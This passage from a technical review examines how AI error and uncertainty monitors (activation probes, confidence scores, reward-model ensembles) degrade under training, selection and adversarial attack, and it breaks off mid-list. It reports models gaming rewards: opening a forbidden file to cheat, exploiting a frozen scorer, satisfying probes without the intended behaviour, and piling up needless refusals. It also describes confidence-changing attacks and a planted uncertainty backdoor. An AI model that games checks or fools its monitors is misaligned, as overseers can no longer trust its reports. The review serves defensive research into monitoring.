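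Li and colleagues also measured missed errors directly, with the threshold set so that the monitor flagged 20% of correct answers. Diverse supervised training cut the share of errors the monitor missed from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD. These gains require resetting the threshold after training, because entropy also rose on correct answers and the old threshold would flag more than 20% of them.

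Li and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model's semantic entropy also helps predict the original model's errors. An operator could therefore use the original model to answer and the fine-tuned copy only to draw the samples. This would avoid the loss of accuracy but require running two models.

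## Probes on internal activations used as rewards

The rewards discussed so far acted on a model's token probabilities, the agreement between its samples or its stated confidence. None targeted the activations that a probe uses to predict whether an answer is correct, so a probe might keep working after the output signals have failed. But every training step changes the weights that produce those activations, and a developer can also use a probe's score as the reward. In most of the experiments below, a probe fitted before training still ranked cases fairly well afterwards, though its threshold sometimes no longer worked. Probe performance fell most when training could change the scored activations directly.

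### How training can break a probe

A linear probe gives an activation vector $h$ the score $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $b$ is a constant. Suppose right answers score 1 on average, wrong answers score −1, and the threshold is 0. If training adds the same vector $d$ to every activation, every score changes by $w \cdot d$. If that change is 1.5, wrong answers score 0.5 on average and most of them pass. The ranking of answers stays the same, so raising the threshold by 1.5 restores the monitor's original accuracy.

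Training can also change the difference $\delta$ between the average activations on right and wrong answers. The probe's scores reflect only $w \cdot \delta$. If $w \cdot \delta$ shrinks while the difference grows in another direction, the old probe ranks answers less accurately, but a new probe can use the new direction.

An old probe can still work after $\delta$ changes direction. With $w = (1, 0)$, a change from $\delta = (1, 0)$ to $\delta = (1, 1.2)$ turns the difference by 50 degrees, yet $w \cdot \delta$ is 1 in both cases. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), the direction separating reasoning from memorization turned by about 63 degrees on average during GRPO (a mean cosine of 0.45), but we can't infer from that angle alone how much accuracy an old probe would lose.

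### What remains after ordinary post-training

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* whether post-training removes information about uncertainty from a model's hidden states (activations). They trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of a TriviaQA question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They report these probe accuracies for reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts.

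| Post-training | Reasoning model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | GLM-Z1-32B | 68.1% | 70.8% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | 54.5% | 34.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| Supervised only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.2% | 47.2% |

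They conclude that models trained with only one of the two methods partly lose the information, while models trained with both keep it. But these figures are probably not probe results. All but one of the ten (the 53.9% for MiMo) match, to the decimal place, the TriviaQA accuracy that the paper reports elsewhere for the same models. An accuracy of 15.5% is also implausible for a yes/no prediction. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero answered 15.5% of the questions correctly, so a probe that always predicted "wrong" would have scored about 84.5%. The table therefore doesn't show whether the hidden states lost the information.

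The calibration results are separate and more credible, but they concern outputs rather than internal activations. With confidence measured as agreement among ten sampled answers, expected calibration error rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, which had only supervised training. It fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-Z1-32B.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) provide better evidence about hidden states in *Honesty Is a Race*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic problems about whether a goal follows from a list of facts and rules. The training rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a valid proof, and in some runs the model learned to give that answer almost every time. A linear probe fitted before this training still separated derivable from underivable goals in ten such models, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

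But with its original cutoff, the probe classified 55% to 98% of the underivable goals as derivable, as the model did. A monitor that flagged answers contradicted by the probe would have missed most of these errors, although a new cutoff could have caught many of them. In the runs where the model ended up honest, the probe was still 91% to 99.6% accurate with the original cutoff. The problems are artificial, and the model had trained on similar ones before the probe was fitted, so the truth may be unusually easy to find in its activations.

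*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found a larger drop in the score of a probe that extracts information given in the prompt. During GRPO on code, the original probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint recovered only about half of the drop, giving a score of 0.792. A new probe also doesn't always beat the model's outputs. In Damani and colleagues' correctness-only model, a linear probe ranked answers much worse than the probability of the answer tokens did.

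### Using probes to reward corrections

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, made probe scores part of the reward. They wanted to reduce hallucinations in long factual answers from Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Checking every claim with a web search is expensive, so they trained probes to predict the results of these checks.

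For the training data, Gemma wrote about 77,000 answers, averaging 65 checkable claims each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the claims and checked them with web search. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and could not settle the rest. The researchers then trained four probes on Gemma's activations. Each probe was a small neural network that combined information from many tokens, making it more flexible than a weighted sum.

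Two of the probes form the monitor. One finds the claims in an answer, and the other estimates the probability that each claim is a hallucination. When the monitor flags a claim, the model reconsiders it in a separate context and chooses to maintain, retract or correct it. The other two probes supply rewards, one for retractions and one for corrections, and training never used the monitoring probes as rewards.

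The reward for a retraction or correction is the relevant probe's score multiplied by two ratings from the original Gemma, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. Corrections are harder than retractions because the model must supply a true replacement. Gemini judged 69% of Gemma's retractions successful before training, but only 15% of its corrections. A constraint held the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40 so that the model would not always retract.

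Training lasted 360 steps. Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

### Why the reward probes ran on a frozen copy

During training, the reward probes scored the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed text written by the policy, the model being trained. They did not use the policy's own activations. A given correction therefore received the same probe score at step 360 as at step 1, and the policy could get a higher score only by writing something different.

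Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a later paper from Goodfire, separate the two ways in which training can raise a probe's score. Let $s_\theta(y)$ be the score of text $y$ when the policy itself, with weights $\theta$, supplies the activations. The gradient of the average score is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[s_\theta(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[s_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\, s_\theta(y)\right].$$

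The first term makes high-scoring text more likely. The second changes the activations so that the same text scores higher. With a frozen copy, the score doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the second term is zero.

A developer can also use the policy's own activations and treat the score as a fixed number when computing each update. This removes the second term too, but every update still changes the activations, so the score of a given text can drift during training. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a probe on a frozen copy to detect unfaithful reasoning and determine whether a response keeps its reward for a correct answer.

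Freezing the scorer doesn't stop the policy from finding text that scores high for the wrong reasons. For example, Zhao and colleagues' model exploited a frozen scorer by appending an already solved problem. Prasad and colleagues' checks for legibility and relevance make that kind of exploit harder.

### Where the 58% reduction came from

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original Gemma. For each flagged claim it sampled 32 responses, took a majority vote on whether to retract or correct, and kept the response with the highest probe score. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

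- 10 percentage points came from the trained policy hallucinating less in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting the corrections and retractions into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points came from resolving the flagged hallucinations themselves.

Only part of the 58% reduction comes from training, since the original Gemma achieved roughly 31% with the same monitor and its own corrections inserted as it wrote. Without running any probes, a user of the trained model would get only the 10-point drop. That drop doesn't seem to come from saying less, since the trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer and the original averaged 63.6. Most benchmark scores barely changed, although accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

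### Did the monitor survive?

During deployment, the monitoring probes run on the trained policy's activations. With a fixed threshold of 0.7 and corrections inserted during writing, 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations (precision 0.85), and they missed 44% of all hallucinations (recall 0.56). Without the inserted corrections, precision was 0.88 and recall was 0.61.

Suppose the original model would make 100 hallucinations. The first two parts of the reduction remove 45, leaving 55. The monitor flags 31 of these, and the policy correctly fixes or retracts 18 of those 31 (58%). The net reduction at this stage is only 13, perhaps because the monitor also flags about five correct claims, which the policy may then spoil. About 42 hallucinations remain, most of which the monitor never flagged.

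These results show that the monitor was still useful after training, but not whether it was as good as before. Its AUROC on held-out data from the original model was 0.94, but that test used claims Gemini had already located. After training, the monitor had to find the claims itself. Prasad and colleagues do not report precision and recall for the original model under the same conditions, so the 44% miss rate could have been about as high before training.

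A direct test of the reward probes compared scores from the trained policy's activations with scores from a second model's activations. The system used each set of scores to choose among 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the chosen responses succeeded about equally often. An operator can therefore run the reward probes on the trained policy without keeping a second model in memory.

Prasad and colleagues take this as evidence that training preserved the probes' ranking of responses. The result is encouraging because these probes had been the target of optimization, but it comes from a single training run and tests only the choice between responses to the same claim. If training had raised all the scores by the same amount, the probes would still have selected the same responses, but a monitor with a fixed threshold could have failed.

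The reward probes were also more effective than the model's own ratings for selecting responses. With 256 responses per claim from the original Gemma, selecting by probe score gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than selecting by Gemma's ratings from 1 to 10.

The study covers one model and a short training run, and Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final results. If Gemini consistently accepts a certain kind of false claim, the probes could learn to reward it and the evaluation would count it as an improvement. The researchers checked some of the labels by hand to reduce this risk. They argue that the wanted behaviour was easier for the policy to learn than evading the probes, but accept that more training could change this. In other experiments, including some in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026),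 models learned to satisfy a probe without adopting the behaviour it was meant to encourage.

### Letting the gradient through the probe

Fel and colleagues measured how much a monitor degrades when the gradient includes the second term. Their probes detect cheating and harmful content rather than uncertainty. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to write arithmetic expressions that reach a target number. The prompt gave only a range containing the target, and the exact number was in a file the model was told not to open. In the other experiment, Mistral and Llama models responded to harmful requests. The table compares the original probes before and after training. It also includes new probes fitted after the training in which the gradient passed through the score.

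| Probe detects | Measure | Before training | After training with gradient through the score | After training with the score as a reward only | New probe after training with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the forbidden file | Balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two classes, so 0.5 is chance. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the threshold, so part of the drop to 0.87–0.90 could come from a shift in scores that a new threshold would correct.

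Ordinary GRPO taught the model to cheat by opening the file every time. Every probe-based reward nearly eliminated this cheating, including the one that let the gradient through, so good behaviour after training doesn't guarantee that the original monitor still works.

Blocking the gradient seems to matter more than freezing the copy. In the harmfulness experiment, the original probe's AUROC was 0.84 for Mistral and 0.85 for Llama, whether the reward came from a frozen copy or from the current policy with the gradient blocked. With the frozen copy, the direction of the average difference between harmful and safe activations in Mistral rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe's AUROC fell by only 0.03, so a change in direction need not harm a probe.

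Both methods had problems under longer training. After 400 updates with the gradient passing through the score, the original probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.30, which means it tended to rate harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. New probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87. Under the frozen-copy reward, the AUROC of Llama's original probes stayed within 0.03 of the control run's at every layer, but the answers became less useful, as long training eventually produced moralizing passages and repeated refusals that scored well as harmless. The harmfulness results come from one run per setting.

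### Probe rewards for reducing toxicity

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared two ways of training a model with linear probes that detect toxic responses. The model was Gemma-3-1B, which is small and had no alignment training. In supervised training on toxic comments, they added the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss, so the gradient passed through the probe. In preference training with DPO, they used the probe only to choose which of five sampled responses to prefer and which to reject.

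The table shows the AUROC of three kinds of probe after training. Held-out probes were fitted before training but not used in it, and retrained probes were fitted on the trained model's activations.

| Training | Toxic responses | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no probe penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
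| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, preferences from a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

With one probe in the supervised loss, its AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after the same training without the penalty. Retraining the probe raised it to 0.973. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the penalty lowered all the scores but mostly preserved their order, so a lower threshold would restore much of the lost accuracy. The penalty did little to reduce toxic responses. The difference between 38% and 35% is three responses out of 100, and the original model's rate was 22%.

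DPO reduced toxicity much more, from a starting rate of 23%, while the probes used in training kept an AUROC of at least 0.977. Wehner and Fritz propose that learning to tell preferred from rejected responses encourages the model to keep the features that the probe detects. A simpler explanation, consistent with Fel and colleagues' results, is that no gradient passed through the probe. Neither idea fully explains why probes also did worse after DPO with a text classifier, which doesn't involve a probe. In that case, retrained probes scored lower than held-out ones (0.770 against 0.866). With enough data, a probe fitted to the trained model should do at least as well as an old one, so noise is a likely cause. Only 11% of that model's responses were toxic, so the retrained probes had few toxic examples to learn from, and each result comes from a single run.

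## Selecting outputs and models by their uncertainty scores

Selecting answers or models by a confidence score puts optimization pressure on the score without changing any weights. The simplest method, best-of-n, samples $n$ answers to a question and returns the one with the highest score. Selection doesn't change any answer's score, but the answers users see are no longer typical of the model.

Best-of-n selection can apply as much optimization pressure as training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) calculates the highest average reward that any method can reach at a given KL divergence from the starting model. On one summarization task and one safety task, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. The divergence under best-of-n is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 3.6 for 100 samples. It grows so slowly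 with n that reaching the largest divergence in the comparison took almost 10,000 samples per question.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed why the best-looking option tends to disappoint. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each is estimated with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by that amount on average. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, it averages 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which replaced the 0.22 originally printed.

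The same thing happens when a system selects answers. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the best of 100 answers scores $2.51 \times 1.41 \approx 3.5$ on average. Quality accounts for half the variance of the scores, so the highest-scoring answer has an average true quality of about 1.8, half its score, and noise accounts for the rest.

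*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general formula. If $V$ is the variance of the noise, $\lambda$ the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality, and $m_n$ the average maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, then

$$\text{average overestimate} = \sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}\; m_n.$$

In this model, selection always helps. With 1,000 answers, the winner's score averages 4.6 and its quality averages 2.3. An operator who knows how noisy the scores are can halve each one, which is a case of the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend. Halving doesn't change which answer wins, but it makes the winner's score match its quality on average.

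### How more samples can make things worse

Accuracy falls as $n$ grows only if errors are more common at the very top of the confidence scale than just below it. Even rare confident errors can have this effect. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of samples, with moderate confidence. In 38% it gives various wrong answers with low confidence, and in 2% it makes an error with higher confidence than any right answer. Best-of-n then succeeds if the samples include a right answer and no confident error, which has probability $0.98^n - 0.38^n$.

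| Samples | Accuracy of the most confident answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 64 | 27% |

The first few samples help because they give the system a correct answer to choose over the low-confidence errors. After that, each new sample mainly adds another chance of a confident error. A majority vote over 64 samples would almost always be right here.

Selecting outputs by confidence can also cause more wrong answers to pass a monitor's threshold. Suppose half of all questions are easy, and the model answers them with high confidence and 95% accuracy. On the hard half, only one answer in ten has high confidence, and half of those are right. With one sample per question, a monitor that passes only high-confidence answers passes 55% of all answers, and 9% of those it passes are wrong. If the system instead draws 16 samples per question and keeps the most confident one, the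 model gives at least one high-confidence answer to 81% of hard questions. The monitor then passes 91% of the selected answers, and 25% of those it passes are wrong.

Before selection, the monitor caught hard questions because most answers to them had low confidence, but selection discards those answers. In this example, the average confidence of all 16 samples would still separate hard questions from easy ones. An operator who selects answers by confidence should therefore base the monitor on all the samples.

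### Accuracy with self-certainty

*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested selecting outputs by self-certainty, which Intuitor later used as a training reward. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B with 8 and 64 samples per question.

| Questions | First usable answer | Highest self-certainty | Majority vote | Ranked vote |
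|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 82.1% | 87.3% → 88.9% | 89.4% → 91.0% | 89.5% → 91.0% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 49.1% | 54.6% → 56.7% | 58.6% → 63.4% | 58.9% → 64.1% |
| CRUXEval (predicting program output) | 42.9% | 45.4% → 45.8% | 47.6% → 50.4% | 47.9% → 50.9% |

Picking the most confident of several answers beat taking a single answer, but most of the gain came from the first eight samples. It never did as well as a majority vote. It may be most useful for tasks such as writing programs, where a vote is impossible because two samples are rarely identical. On such tasks, accuracy kept rising with more samples.

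The ranked vote combines both methods. It gives $(n - r + 1)^p$ votes to the answer with the $r$-th highest self-certainty, so $p = 0$ is a plain majority vote and a very large $p$ selects the top-ranked answer. The table uses $p = 1.2$. At $p = 2$, accuracy on MATH with 64 samples dropped to 60.0%, below that of the plain vote. Confidence adds a little information to a vote, but weighting it too heavily lowers accuracy.

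Other confidence measures did worse with many samples. When Kang and colleagues selected responses by entropy or perplexity on a newer set of mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off or declined beyond 16 samples. Selecting by perplexity favoured responses that never reached an answer, many of them repetitive.

The largest reversal came from choosing the final answer whose supporting samples had the highest average self-certainty. Accuracy on MATH fell from 46.9% with 8 samples to 32.9% with 64. The optimizer's curse probably explains this. A common answer has dozens of supporting samples, so its average is close to the typical score. An answer that appears only once is scored on a single noisy sample. With 64 samples there are many such answers, so one of them is likely to score unusually high.

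### Filtering by confidence before a vote

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepConf, which samples up to 512 solutions per problem, discards the less confident ones and takes a confidence-weighted vote among the rest. One of its confidence measures uses the lowest average over any stretch of 2,048 tokens, because a solution can fail at one weak step. In the best-known result, keeping only the 10% of solutions with the highest confidence near the end raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on the AIME 2025 competition from 97.0% to 99.9%.

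The table shows what happened as the filter became stricter, using the weakest-stretch measure. HMMT is another mathematics competition.

| Model | Competition (2025) | All solutions, plain vote | Top 90% | Top 50% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME | 82.6% | 82.7% | 83.6% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT | 69.6% | 69.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME | 82.6% | 82.7% | 79.5% | 77.9% |
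| Qwen3-8B | HMMT | 60.1% | 60.3% | 60.6% | 63.1% |

The strict filter helped in 12 of 20 combinations of model and competition and hurt in 8. The changes ranged from a gain of 9.4 percentage points to a loss of 4.7, with an average gain of 1.2. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems on which confidence concentrates on a wrong answer. Keeping the top 90% was much safer but gained only 0.2 points on average.

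DeepSeek-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the solutions of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. In the AIME rows, the two models were equally accurate under a plain vote, but the same filter improved one model's accuracy and reduced the other's by almost the same amount. So a developer can't assume that a filter tuned on one version of a model will suit the next. The competition has only 30 problems, though, so each of these changes amounts to between one and two problems.

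The choice of confidence measure also matters. When the filter used average confidence over the whole solution and kept the top 10%, DeepSeek-8B scored 84.3% on HMMT, higher than in the table, but GPT-OSS-120B fell from 92.9% to 80.3% on the same problems.

A 2026 successor, *Fork-Think with Confidence*, uses DeepConf as its state-of-the-art baseline. The newer method saves computation by sharing the beginning of a solution among 32 branches, then combines their answers by majority vote, without weighting them by confidence.

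Systems can also ask a language model to judge the candidates, which is closer to verbalized confidence. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested this with 16 candidate programs per problem and measured how far the judge's approval of the selected programs exceeded their results on real tests. The excess was 0.59 when Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs and 0.38 when the larger Qwen3-8B judged them. Some other judges rejected too many of the same programs under strict instructions and accepted far too many under lenient ones, so a threshold on such scores would be valid only for one prompt.

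A judge that ranks responses well across questions can still be useless for choosing among responses to one question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example in which the best of four responses has a quality of 0.90. If the judge gives all four the top score, the system picks at random and gets an average quality of 0.74.

### Disagreement between reward models as a guard

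In the methods above, high confidence makes an answer more likely to be selected. Uncertainty can also restrain selection based on another score. When a system picks answers by a reward model's score, it tends to pick answers that the reward model overrates. In this failure, called over-optimization, the score keeps rising while true quality falls. If several reward models score each answer, their disagreement may reveal that an answer is overrated.

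Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \ldots, R_k$: taking their mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for their variance,

$$R = \bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(R_i - \bar R\right)^2.$$

Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and −2, and give a second answer scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2. The first answer has the higher mean, 3.6 against 2.8. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the variance penalty reduces these to −0.3 and 2.7, so the second answer ranks higher. It also ranks higher under the lowest-score rule, with 2 against −2.

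Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judges and flipped a quarter of the training labels. Averaging five small reward models still led to over-optimization under best-of-n, but the two cautious rules did not, even with 12,500 samples per prompt. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance.

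Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They built some ensembles from reward models pretrained separately, and others from models that shared pretraining and differed only in later training. On a summarization task, summaries chosen by best-of-n beat the starting model's 90% of the time with a separately pretrained ensemble, 87.3% with one that shared pretraining, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

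But all the members of an ensemble could make the same mistake. In one set of training data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses contained lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, roughly 50% of responses did. In summarization, outputs doubled in length. The reward models all rated these features highly, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can capture uncertainty about close decisions but tend to underestimate it far from their training data, where their members may all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

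If all five reward models give a bad answer a score of 5, the variance is zero and the lowest score is also 5, so neither measure detects the error. Semantic entropy has the same weakness when a model repeats an error across samples.

The earlier best-of-100 example shows how much harm shared errors do. If each reward model's error has a variance of 1, and a share $\rho$ of that variance is common to all the models, then averaging $k$ models leaves an error variance of $\rho + (1-\rho)/k$.

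| Reward models averaged | Error variance left | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Five, independent errors | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Five, half the variance shared | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited, half the variance shared | 0.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

With half the variance shared, five reward models achieve nearly everything that an unlimited number could.

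### Ensembles since 2023

Monteiro Paes and colleagues recently proved that as an ensemble of reward models grows, a model trained on its mean score approaches the result of training on the expected score over the distribution the reward models are drawn from. Any bias in that expected score remains. They did not run new ensemble experiments.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three combining rules are all versions of one formula,

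$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right],$$

where the average is over the possible rewards for an answer. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. In between, the formula is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the two answers in the example get −0.4 and 2.7, almost the same as under the variance penalty. But if every reward model gives a score of 5, the result is 5 at any $\beta$, so a better choice of rule cannot solve the problem of shared errors.

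Another approach is to measure how unusual an answer is. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers to GSM8K problems. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so its error can serve as a penalty. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.2 3B, first at the best number of samples and then at 512 samples. The network was not trained on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks.

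| Selection by | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, the system did best when it chose the most typical answer without using the reward model. This method addresses the weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues identified, since it can flag an unusual answer even when every reward model would score it highly. It protects less against errors the model makes often, because those errors are typical.

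### Choosing the model with fewer flags

A developer can make the same mistake when choosing between models. Suppose checkpoints A and B, two versions of a model saved during training, each get 100 of 1,000 answers wrong. The monitor flags 80% of A's errors, 20% of B's errors, and 5% of the correct answers from either model. Checkpoint C makes only 20 errors, and the monitor flags 80% of them.

| Checkpoint | Errors | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged | Total flags | Errors missed |
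|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 45 | 125 | 20 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 45 | 65 | 80 |
| C | 20 | 16 | 49 | 65 | 4 |

A developer who compares A and B by their flags will choose B, even though B's users see four times as many unflagged errors as A's. The developer also can't tell B from C by their flags, although B lets through 20 times as many errors as C.

Choosing the checkpoint with the fewest flagged errors from among many is subject to the optimizer's curse. The number of flagged errors is the number of errors times the catch rate, so on a logarithmic scale the two add up, like quality and noise in the earlier example. If they vary independently and by the same amount on that scale, about half of the selected checkpoint's advantage will come from a lower catch rate.

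In the radiology study, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 made about the same number of errors, but at the stricter cut-off the monitor flagged 372 of GPT-4o's 706 answers and only about 208 of GPT-4.1's. A developer who chose the model with fewer flags would have picked GPT-4.1, which made twice as many errors that the monitor missed. Nobody in the study chose a model this way, so it shows that this mistake is possible but not how often developers make it.

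Evidence on actual selection comes from studies that used accuracy scores, not uncertainty scores. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models write four new versions of their own instructions at a time, and kept the best version if it beat the current one on a small test set. When that set had 16 questions, the final score on it was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines the same bias in public rankings of language models. Correcting the winner's score there reduces the inflation, but nearly tied models remain hard to rank.

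These studies confirm the statistical effect, but only the part that comes from small test sets. Hu and Tang removed the average bias by scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions. Fresh questions would not expose checkpoint B, because the monitor would miss most of B's errors on those too. Checking 100 randomly chosen answers that the monitor passed from each checkpoint would expose B, because about nine of B's answers would be wrong and most likely none of C's.

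## Attacks that change confidence but not the answer

An attacker can deliberately put pressure on a monitor. Most of the attacks in this section change only the model's confidence score, not its answer, so that the monitor passes wrong answers or rejects right ones. In vision-language models, which answer questions about images, such an attack reversed the ranking of almost every signal tested, though the attacker needed full access to the model.

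### What the attacker can reach

An attacker with full access has the model's weights and can calculate how a small change to an input would change the score. This is realistic for models that anyone can download. An attacker with only query access can send inputs and see the answers and sometimes the scores. Other attackers tamper with the training data, or with the model itself before the operator obtains it. They can plant a backdoor, a change in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

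Researchers hold the answer fixed to isolate the monitor, because a changed answer may be less certain, which would justify a drop in confidence. When the answer stays the same, its correctness does too, so any change in the confidence score is a failure of the monitor alone. Such an attack is also hard to notice because it doesn't change the model's accuracy.

An attack can change a model's confidence without changing its answer because the answer usually reveals little about the probabilities behind it. A model that always picks the most probable token writes "yes" whether "yes" has a probability of 0.99 or 0.51, but its token entropy is much higher in the second case.

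### Early attacks on confidence

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) attacked image classifiers with tiny pixel changes that lowered confidence in correct labels and raised it in incorrect ones, without changing any predicted label. They measured the damage by averaging the error rate on accepted images over all levels of coverage (the share of images accepted). For ResNet50, a standard classifier with 76% accuracy, a random confidence ranking would give an average of 24%, and the worst possible ranking would give 58%. The measured average was 7% before the attack, 46% when the attacker could only query the classifier's labels, and 56% when the attacker had full access.

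The attack also harmed ensembles of classifiers, although larger ensembles resisted it better. In one classifier with a built-in option to reject images, the error rate on accepted images rose from 0.7% to 8.3%. The attacker needs the correct labels or a good substitute, such as another accurate model.

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, planted a backdoor in four language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a trigger. The trigger made the model spread its probability almost evenly over the options while keeping the same answer most probable. When the trigger was a short text, uncertainty rose on 100% of test questions in three models and on 97.2% in the fourth.

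These success rates count any rise in uncertainty, however small, so they do not show how many answers would cross a monitor's threshold. In one model, Mistral-7B, the backdoor was less reliable on medical questions, where it worked 57.2% of the time. On the original test, further fine-tuning of that model on clean questions did not weaken the backdoor, and removing the 20% of weights closest to zero cut its success rate only to 76.8%.

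This backdoor causes false alarms rather than missed errors, but false alarms lengthen the queue for human review. Under the deferral rule of Saketos and colleagues, a longer queue lowers the accuracy the system requires before it accepts an answer, so the false alarms could let more errors through. Zeng and colleagues did not test a backdoor that makes a model look more certain than it is.

### Reversing confidence in vision-language models

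Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of an attack that changes a model's confidence but not its answer, in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They used four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and three sets of questions about images: GQA, VQAv2 and POPE, whose questions are about whether an object is in the picture. For each model and question set, they selected 1,000 answers, half of them wrong.

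The attacker had full access to the model and could change each colour value in the image by up to 3% of its range. The model then had to generate exactly the same answer, character for character, or the changed image did not count. The researchers attacked seven confidence signals:

- the probability of the answer's tokens
- a probe on activations just before the answer
- a probe on activations at the end of the answer
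- two versions of a measure of how stable the answer is under small internal disturbances
- a combination of the individual signals
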